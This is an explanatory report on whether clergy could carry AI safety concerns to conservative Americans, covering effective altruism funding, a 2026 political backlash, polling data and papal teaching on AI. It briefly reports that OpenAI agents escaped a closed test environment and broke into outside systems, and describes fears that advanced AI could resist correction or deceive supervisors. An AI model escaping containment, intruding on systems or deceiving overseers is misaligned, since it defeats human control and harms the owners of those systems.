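# Religious leaders as cross-partisan messengers on advanced AI

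## Why look to religious leaders to speak about AI?

Popes, evangelical pastors and church bodies have all spoken publicly about artificial intelligence, and some organisations that work on AI safety have sought their help, in some cases with money. These organisations want clergy to convey a concern that took shape among researchers, philosophers and technology donors. In the United States, this outreach has a political purpose. Republicans hold the White House, and many conservatives distrust the secular donors who built the AI safety field. Advocates hope that people who would dismiss a warning from a San Francisco research institute will take it seriously from clergy.

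Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people across many tasks, and the more capable systems that companies are trying to build. Developers train these systems on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what a system will do once it can plan well for itself. Safety advocates fear that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human ability in nearly every field, because people might be unable to regain control of it. Some advocates think human extinction is a likely result. Many also worry that AI will soon do much of the work of building its own successors, which would leave people less time to notice mistakes.

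### Effective altruism and the money behind AI safety

Much of the money for work on these dangers has come from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Malaria prevention and farm animal welfare were early favourites.

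The movement came to AI through the same arithmetic. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, before counting the people who would otherwise never be born. "Longtermists", the part of the movement that gives great weight to future generations, do count them, and conclude that few other causes matter as much. The obvious objection is that nobody can measure so small a change in risk. Donors who reasoned this way started early. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Other adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, insists that global health and development have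 for years received much more money than AI (eNCA, 2026, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*).

The label "effective altruist" is hard to apply precisely, and much of the later dispute is about whom it covers. Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the technology billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, belongs to the effective altruism (EA) movement by any ordinary standard. The FTX Future Fund did too. It was funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was the public face of EA until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 and a court convicted him of fraud. Anthropic is harder to classify. Its early staff and funders had deep EA ties, and Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA figure, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, identifies as an effective altruist. Anthropic also pays for political advocacy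 on AI, and opponents tend to count that spending as EA money, though it comes from a company with its own commercial interests.

### How the link became a liability

Before 2026 very few Americans had a view of effective altruism (EA). Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises EA donors, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Some 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of a phrase the researchers had made up. When respondents had to explain the term, only 1–2% showed that they knew it. The researchers then read a short description of the movement to people who did not know it. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to like the idea, but few people in either party disliked it. Among Democrats 67% liked it and 4% disliked it, while among Republicans 50% liked it and 10% disliked it.

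The hostility came in September 2026, after a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside systems. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then called for a slower pace. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 173 million views in under three weeks, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace development.

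President Trump answered on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The Trump adviser David Sacks said groups linked to effective altruism were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised online effort by the administration that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

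A memo that circulated inside the White House the following week made the moral argument against EA. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, attribute it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Its writer accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, and also raised abortion and veganism. The technology executive Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, had already argued, more philosophically, that a movement that weighs all interests on one scale has no reason to put its own country, children or even species first. EA's defenders reject these accusations. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, points to donations that he says should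 save over 340,000 lives, and Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Still, the critics had some evidence to draw on, such as a 2024 survey, cited by Forlini, in which 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left.

Other critics attacked the experts as well as the philosophy. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened AI safety specialists to the people who had policed "disinformation" on social media, whom it regards as partisan censors. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) alleged that an EA network had stage-managed Coxon's resignation, though he thought Coxon's fear was sincere. On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published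 Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation that alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

Wang's evidence consists of connections between people. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the July letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later served as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. That is a substantial tie, but the case against Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is much weaker. It rests on a past job at an institute that promotes technological progress and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The connections establish that some of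 the letter's organisers moved in EA circles and drew on EA money. They don't establish premeditation, since OpenAI's own security failure set events going and the letter openly named both non-profits.

Johnston replied by turning the accusation on the critics. He used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sort them into nine lines of attack, including that EA is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups with industry links such as Leading the Future. He concedes that AI safety groups are themselves well funded and that some of the loudest critics have no known industry ties. Because he chose accounts that were pushing the story, his figures cannot be used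 to estimate how much of the whole backlash the industry produced. Posts would also spike after a viral event whether or not anyone coordinated them. Johnston is not a neutral party, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025) he discussed using the tactics of animal rights campaigners against AI companies.

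Dislike of EA also extends well beyond the right. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing *New Republic*, attacked it as a justification for oligarchy. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy". Conservative attacks have continued too, with *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026) appearing on the conservative site Townhall in December.

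How much any of this hurts the cause is debatable. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, garrison (2026) argues that a popular policy keeps its support even when unpopular people endorse it. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, for example, many right-wingers said they disliked him but agreed with him. He allows a possible exception for funders who are famous as partisans, such as George Soros. EA was far too obscure to qualify in early 2025, but the September campaign looks like an attempt to make it famous as a partisan funder.

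### The argument for religious messengers

If the problem is who speaks about AI, the solution is to find different speakers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests a general version of this idea, that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base. The case for clergy is more specific and rests on several claims, any of which could be false.

People judge a claim partly by who makes it. Political scientists call information about who holds or backs a position a source cue. A voter who has no time to study how AI systems behave can still ask whether the person raising the alarm is someone he usually trusts. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gives an unkind illustration. "Paul", head of AI security, asks Congress for limits on the open release of AI models, and the members soon notice how much he resembles "Saul", head of AI safety, who has been a fixture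 of the debate for years. Changing the job title achieves little if listeners are reacting to the kind of person in front of them. For source cues to help here, the audience has to notice who is speaking, and its views on AI have to be loose enough for the speaker to matter. (Experiments on religious cues in particular come later.)

Supporters of this approach also argue that conservative believers share an identity and a moral vocabulary with their clergy. A pastor who warns about AI can start from the Jewish and Christian teaching that human beings are made in God's image and so have a worth no machine shares. It would be hard to accuse him of putting animals above families. But the shared identity must also give him influence on technology policy, where a congregation may see no reason to defer to him, and that influence must hold up when another trusted voice disagrees. Pew Research Center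 (2026) describes "Faith First Conservatives," who stand out for their views on religion and morality and are also unwavering supporters of President Trump. They may hear conflicting views on AI from their pastors and the president.

Clergy also have no obvious stake in the AI industry or in EA. Critics accuse EA both of scheming against the AI companies and of being too close to them, and clergy are harder to accuse of either. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the second complaint and wants "humanists" to take the lead. But the clergy's independence helps only if listeners believe in it, and still do if they learn that AI safety donors have made grants to faith groups. Anyone willing to trace past jobs and donations, as Wang did, could do the same for a church charity.

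Two further conditions usually go unstated. Clergy have to say something close to what the advocates want people to hear, but a church may care more about AI's effects on work or family life than about losing control of a superintelligence. Believers who are persuaded also have to care enough to press their representatives.

### Who speaks for a church

Religious leaders have very different kinds of authority. The pope heads a single hierarchy of more than a billion Catholics and appoints its bishops. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter, is among the most authoritative documents he issues, and the Second Vatican Council taught that Catholics owe serious assent to papal teaching even when a pope does not claim to be teaching infallibly. That duty is strongest on faith and moral principle. A Catholic may accept the principle behind a law or treaty the pope favours and still think the policy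 mistaken. Protestants may respect the pope but are not bound to obey him.

The churches of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, govern themselves. Each year they send delegates to a national meeting to vote on resolutions, which express the meeting's opinion but do not bind any congregation. A resolution therefore carries weight mainly as evidence that thousands of pastors and lay people from conservative churches considered a text and a majority approved it. The convention's public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), can then take the text to Congress as a sign of where Southern Baptists stand.

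An association of churches reaches more people but has less authority over them. The National Association of Evangelicals, for example, includes dozens of denominations along with individual congregations and charities. Its officers can speak on behalf of a very large constituency, but they cannot discipline a member who disagrees, and many people in member churches will never have heard of a given statement, let alone voted on it.

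An independent pastor answers to no bishop or convention. His authority rests on the trust of people who chose his church and can leave it, or who follow his broadcasts. He can speak on AI the day a story breaks, without a committee's approval, and his congregation may take him more seriously than it takes any national body. But his statements don't bind other pastors, who are free to preach the opposite.

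## What do conservative and religious Americans already think about AI?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 generally suggest that most conservatives already worry about AI, although Republican worry is milder than Democratic worry and seems to have weakened during 2026. This existing worry would make a pastor's job easier, because he would only have to convince listeners that it is worth a call to their representative, rather than first persuade them that AI could be harmful.

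### Is AI moving too fast?

In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 adult citizens for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June, 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did 71% of Democrats and 59% of independents. Almost nobody in any group wanted it to go faster. YouGov (2026) had asked a similar question three weeks earlier and got somewhat higher figures. Those answers add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no "not sure" option, which may account for much of the difference.

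The parties then moved apart. By late July, the Republican figure had dropped to 56% in YouGov's polling. The newest figures come from an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, ten days after President Trump called the danger a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly.

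| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Republicans saying "too fast" | Democrats saying "too fast" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 68% | 77% | 9 points |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 56% | 68% | 12 points |
| 24–28 September | Labow (AP-NORC) | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

The last row uses a different panel and different wording. Each sample contains only several hundred Republicans, so swings of several points could be chance, but the ten-point fall in two months is less likely to be. That fall came before the September campaign against effective altruism, so the campaign cannot have started it.

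Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say "more concerned", but by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew figures reprinted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Among the whole public, the share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following summer, and has barely changed since. In June 2026 it was again 52%, with 9% more excited than concerned and 37% equally concerned and excited, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

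Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". A University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults a year earlier, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference. On a five-point scale of risk to society, 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats gave one of the top two answers. Some of the contrast between the surveys may be due to changes in opinion over that year. The Wisconsin survey also began by describing AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, so its respondents were not rating the danger of superintelligence.

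Many Republicans also expect to benefit from AI. In YouGov's poll from the end of May, 46% thought it would have a positive effect on their own lives and 28% a negative one, while among Democrats and independents, more expected a negative effect than a positive one. People can find a chatbot useful at work and still think AI is moving too fast. More Republicans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, and 52% opposed building a data centre in their own community. A pastor who told this audience that AI was simply bad would contradict what many of them have concluded from using it.

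### From worry to policy

Most of the published figures measure whether people say they are worried about AI. Voters have to care more than that to rank AI above prices or immigration, and more still to support a particular rule, despite its drawbacks, when a politician they trust opposes it.

A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted on 15–18 May 2026, comes closest to measuring how much priority voters give AI. It found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked to choose, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But the urgency question didn't ask voters to compare AI with other issues, so they may consider many other issues just as urgent.

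In the September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares in both parties. This finding is the closest of those here to safety advocates' central fear, and it shows that Republicans do not need religious leaders to persuade them that people should stay in control. Similar shares of the two parties also gave high priority to technological innovation, which the industry appeals to when it resists regulation. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

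Regulation in general also has broad support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, describes a late 2025 poll in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported "strict" regulation. The pollsters found that party made no significant difference after controlling for other characteristics, but these included ideology, which is a large part of what separates the parties, so the finding is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

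"Strict" and "too little" don't specify a policy, and there is less agreement when the question says who would act. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, found that 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. So many of the Republicans who want regulation probably doubt that Washington can do it well. The Republican figure was down from 70% in 2024, while the Democratic figure had risen 20 points to 74%. The obvious explanation is that the presidency passed from one party to the other in between. That may also be why Republicans became less worried about AI's pace, since people tend to worry less when their own party is in power.

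The parties disagree about working with other countries on AI. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other governments, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Many of the safety movement's proposals for limiting superintelligence depend on an international agreement, because a country that slows down alone leaves its rivals free to continue. A religious leader who backed such an agreement would be asking most Republicans to change their position, which is much harder than confirming an unease they already have.

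There is less evidence on the strongest proposals. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow and heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The question about a pause mentioned safety but no drawbacks. Support would probably fall if respondents heard that a pause might lead to job losses or help China.

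Neither party has a secure lead on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Other polls that month disagreed about which party was ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. Voters who don't yet associate an issue with a party should be easier for an outsider to reach, which is somewhat encouraging for people who want clergy to speak about AI.

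### Religious Americans on AI in society

Practising Christians seem to be more positive about AI than American adults overall. Barna, a research company that studies American Christians, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025. According to Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 62% of practising Christians thought AI was making the world a better place, against 53% of all adults. They were also 13 points more likely to say it was improving their own lives. But 57% of them called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults.

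Frequent use may explain some of this optimism. In a Barna survey, 44% of practising Christians said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of adults overall, and people who use a tool that often presumably find it useful. The figures warrant caution because Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, and filled quotas rather than drawing a random sample. The practising Christians surveyed also include many Democrats, so their answers cannot be taken as the views of religious conservatives.

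Pastors are more worried about AI than their congregants are. In a separate Barna survey of 442 Protestant pastors that December, 72% called AI a threat, although 55% thought it was making the world better. Pastors also use it much less, and only 16% said they often use it in their personal lives. A safety group should therefore be able to find willing clergy, but it is less certain that those clergy can persuade congregations that like the technology more than they do.

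A religious argument about what makes human beings special would at least start from a feeling many Americans share. In the Wisconsin survey, 64% agreed that AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59% expected it to cross boundaries that should never be crossed. In YouGov's spring poll, 83% endorsed a line from Pope Leo XIV, presented without his name, about AI's inability to know what love or friendship means. Fewer people reject AI outright, with 29% of the Wisconsin respondents saying humanity should not have the power to create it at all.

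### Worry about AI in church

Surveys of churchgoers often ask what AI will do to religion itself. Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptist publishing house, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online in September 2025, according to Christianity Daily. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Concern was higher among those with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%), and higher among Baptists (62%) than Methodists (48%). Of the most frequent attenders, 26% said they had no such concern, compared with 31% of people who came one to three times a month.

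Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 83% of practising Christians worry about AI misinterpreting scripture and 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. Catholics seem comfortable with more modest uses, such as translation and newsletters, though the evidence in Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) comes from a church software vendor and covers only about 300 Catholics. None of this is evidence of concern about losing control of advanced AI, since a believer can fear a chatbot that preaches without worrying about a laboratory that automates its own research.

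Churchgoers are also split on whether they want to hear about AI from the pulpit. In the Lifeway survey, 42% said they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI and 43% disagreed. Interest was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 53%, and lowest among those over 65, at 33%. Yet older people are apparently more likely to want the government to act on AI. In the Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over called regulation urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30.

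### How far do Republicans and Democrats trust clergy?

Republicans trust the church far more than Democrats do. In Gallup's poll of 1–15 June 2026, 57% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the church or organised religion, as did 29% of independents and 17% of Democrats. MinistryWatch's *Americans’ Trust in the Church Keeps Sliding* (2026) puts the figure for all adults at 33%, two points above the record low. Only 20% of adults had that much confidence in large technology companies, a new low, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, and the share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in a year.

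The partisan gap narrows when Gallup asks about clergy as people. In December 2025, Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* found that Republicans and Republican leaners were 15 points more likely than Democrats and Democratic leaners to rate the clergy's honesty and ethics highly. Only 27% of all adults did so, down from 56% in the early 2000s. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* calls this the steepest decline of any profession.

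The partisan gap in trust is mostly good news for safety advocates, because clergy could bring conservatives to a cause that Democrats already favour. But it also limits how "cross-partisan" clergy can be. With 17% of Democrats confident in the church, few clergy could bring Democrats to a cause that conservatives favour.

Clergy cannot reach most Republicans from the pulpit. WashU's *Believing and Belonging* found that 78% of Republicans have a religious affiliation but only 33% regularly attend services. If Republican churchgoers are as open to sermons on AI as Protestant churchgoers in general, roughly one in seven Republicans attends regularly and would welcome such a sermon. The rest would have to hear a religious leader's message through the news, friends or family. Many people who respect the clergy still dislike political preaching. Christian Daily's *More Americans say religion is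 gaining influence* (2026) reports that most Americans want churches to stay out of politics.

General trust may not carry over to AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Barna came closest to asking about clergy directly. One in three practising Christians said they wanted their own pastor's guidance on navigating AI, and 12% of pastors felt ready to give it. Parents and office workers probably want help with homework and chatbots well before they want a view on superintelligence.

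## What has the Catholic Church said about advanced AI?

Two popes have asked governments to bring AI under international control. Francis called for a binding treaty in December 2023, and Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI in May 2026. Both have spoken mostly about the harm people do to one another with AI, especially in war and at work. They have said less about the fear behind much AI safety research, that a very capable system might escape human control. In January 2025, two Vatican departments wrote that this fear deserved serious attention but ranked human misuse ahead of it.

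### Francis and the call for a treaty

The Vatican began with a voluntary pledge, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life, the body that advises the pope on bioethics, launched in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM signed it, along with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call came nearly three years before ChatGPT and reflects the concerns of that time, such as facial recognition and software that makes decisions about people without explaining them. It has no means of enforcement, but it has brought religious leaders together. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, and leaders from several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

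In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis urged governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" on both the development and use of AI (section 8). Including development matters because a treaty on use alone could forbid a weapon and still leave companies free to train whatever systems they liked. He did not say who would enforce the treaty. In section 4 he also warned that "we risk losing control over ourselves". He was writing about people who want to overcome every limit, including death, and end up ruled by that desire, rather than about the loss of control over AI that safety researchers warn of.

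In June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, where he called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool." He argued that a machine can choose among options by applying set criteria or drawing statistical inferences, but only a person can decide, because a decision requires wisdom about what is good. He gave the example of software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It uses data about people in similar categories to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend, so it cannot allow for the possibility that this prisoner will surprise everybody. He said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices AI programs make.

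In the prisoner example, a judge who follows the software's score without thinking gives up control of the sentence, even though the software works as its makers intended. The remedy is to insist that the judge decide, but that would not help much against a system that had learned to deceive its supervisors, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and existential risk

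The fullest Vatican text on AI from Francis's time is *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a note of 117 paragraphs. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published it on 28 January 2025 with the pope's approval. Much of it concerns the word "intelligence". The departments argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, relationships and a desire for truth, while in AI the word refers only to performing tasks. They fear that people who forget the difference will start to value one another by performance, and so think less of the unborn, the unconscious and the very old. They hold that everyone has the same worth, whatever they can do, because everyone is made in the image of God.

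A Catholic can believe that machines never really think and still fear them, because a thing doesn't need to understand anything to be dangerous. A virus, for example, can kill millions of people.

Advanced AI first comes up in paragraph 9. The departments describe the hope of building artificial general intelligence, a single system that could do any task a human mind can do, and note that some people expect it to lead to superintelligence. They report that others fear such systems could one day "eclipse the human person", while still others welcome the change. They don't say how likely they think any of this is.

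*Antiqua et Nova* discusses extinction much later, in its passage on war. It first condemns lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person directing each strike. Paragraph 101 then says that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale. For that reason, it says, some AI researchers see an "existential risk", meaning a threat to the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, and this danger "demands serious attention". Paragraph 102 says that the theoretical risks deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with bad intentions will misuse AI, as they have misused other tools throughout history.

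A safety advocate who quotes paragraph 101 should therefore quote paragraph 102 as well. The departments raise extinction while discussing weapons, so a reader will picture an arsenal that has become too destructive. Safety researchers also worry about losing control of an ordinary commercial system built to write software or run a business, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent that.

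The departments observe that some scientists and futurists expect extraordinary things from artificial general intelligence, and that people who have drifted away from God may look to AI for meaning. They warn in paragraphs 104 and 105 that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. They say AI may be even more seductive than the idols of the Bible, because those idols had mouths but could not speak, while AI can speak or at least seem to. In their view, people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity and would become slaves to their own work.

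This objection applies even if AI is not dangerous in the way safety researchers mean. A perfectly obedient superintelligence that gave excellent advice might tempt more people to let it tell them how to live. Technical work that made such a system safe would not reduce the religious problem and might make it worse.

### Leo XIV's first year

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the condition of workers in the industrial revolution. He said AI was part of another industrial revolution and posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". On 12 May he told journalists that AI had immense potential but required responsibility and discernment.

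A pope who takes *Rerum Novarum* as his precedent will naturally look for fair terms on which people can live with a new technology. In that 1891 encyclical, Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also defended a just wage and the right of workers to form associations. He did not ask anyone to stop building factories, and he did not have to consider whether the technology might kill owners and workers alike.

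Leo's other statements that year were mostly about how AI affects the people who use it or work alongside it. In an interview published in September 2025, he said he had refused to allow an AI version of himself that would have given people online audiences with "the pope". He also stressed that human dignity is closely tied to work. In a November message to a congress on AI and medicine, published as *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), he placed the digital revolution at the centre of what Francis had called an "epochal change". He was warmer in his message to the Builders AI Forum, a meeting in Rome of people who work on AI for the Church. InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV calls for orienting artificial intelligence towards the service* (2025) reports that he told them everything people create shares in God's creative work and so has ethical and spiritual significance.

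On 5 December he spoke to a conference on AI and the environment. In the address, which appears in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5* (2025), he said that AI had opened new horizons for creativity, but that he had serious concerns about its effect on people's openness to truth and beauty and on their capacity for wonder. Many parents and teachers share these worries about character and attention, which are very different from the risk of a laboratory losing control of its most capable model.

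### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican published it ten days later with the notice *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Catholic magazine Omnes, which published the full text as *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), put its reading time at 132 minutes.

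The encyclical also outranks anything the Vatican had issued on AI before. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* treats *Antiqua et Nova* as the ethical groundwork, and argues that the encyclical gives AI the full weight of papal social teaching instead of adding it as an extra topic. A Catholic politician would find an encyclical harder to set aside than *Antiqua et Nova*, which was a note from two Vatican departments.

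Leo begins with two biblical stories about building. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to make a name for themselves by building a tower that reaches heaven, and the project collapses when they can no longer understand one another. Leo contrasts Babel with a city that people build with God. He also recalls Nehemiah, who gathered discouraged people to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. In his launch address, published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he added that the walls do not justify shutting anyone out, and that the story invites everyone to do their part. Nehemiah's people also build, so the comparison does not support the idea that Christians should reject technology as such, and Leo told the audience, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence."

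He then reviews Catholic social teaching since Leo XIII. The introduction to *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists four principles he reaffirms: human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity. Each has a fairly definite meaning in Catholic thought and bears on AI.

Human dignity is the worth that every person has regardless of ability. The common good means the conditions that allow everybody to flourish, so a technology that made a country richer but left many of its people with nothing to do would not serve it. Effective altruists, by contrast, tend to add up expected benefits. At the launch, Leo quoted Paul VI's phrase about the good of "each man and the whole man" and explained that "each" means nobody may be left at the margins of the digital transformation.

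Subsidiarity is the principle that the smallest body able to handle a decision should make it. Families and schools can decide whether children should use chatbots, but no town can supervise a company training one of the world's most capable models, and a national government may struggle to do so if the company's rivals are abroad. The principle can therefore support both local choice and an international regulator. Solidarity is the duty people owe to those harmed by AI, including people in poorer countries who had no say in how companies built it.

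Leo continues the argument of *Antiqua et Nova* about the limits of machines. At the launch he said each person has a freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship "that no machine can replace or block". The encyclical applies this view of the person to work and truth before turning to power. Catholic teaching, especially John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on labour, holds that work matters because of the person who does it, not only because of what it produces. On that view, a government could not fully make up for mass unemployment by sending people money. Leo similarly said that nobody can be reduced to productivity, cognitive performance or data.

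He connects truth with peace, and warned at the launch that if technology weakens people's critical sense, "peace itself is at risk". He also links war to power, because AI is changing how armies fight and the people who make decisions about it seldom hear from those who will live with the results. He ends with the hope of a "civilization of love", a phrase he takes from Paul VI and John Paul II.

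### What "disarming" AI means

The word "disarmed" made headlines. Leo XIV admitted at the launch that it was strong and said he had chosen it deliberately, to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared AI with nuclear technology. The Church has long campaigned for nuclear disarmament because it believes that any great technical power needs moral judgement and public control. Leo said AI must similarly be freed from the ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

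Leo's call to "disarm" AI is broader than arms control, and in one respect milder. His examples of what had troubled him included algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or jobs. He also said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. A government can give up its warheads and keep its power stations, and on this analogy it could "disarm" AI and keep developing it. Leo did not call for a halt to AI research in that speech. He went on to say that disarming "is not enough" and that "we must build."

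The nuclear comparison is also less helpful with advanced AI than with autonomous weapons. Inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb, or at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But a general-purpose AI model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or attackers exploit them. Public control of such a model has to cover what it can do and who can use those abilities, because its owner's peaceful intentions do little to prevent misuse.

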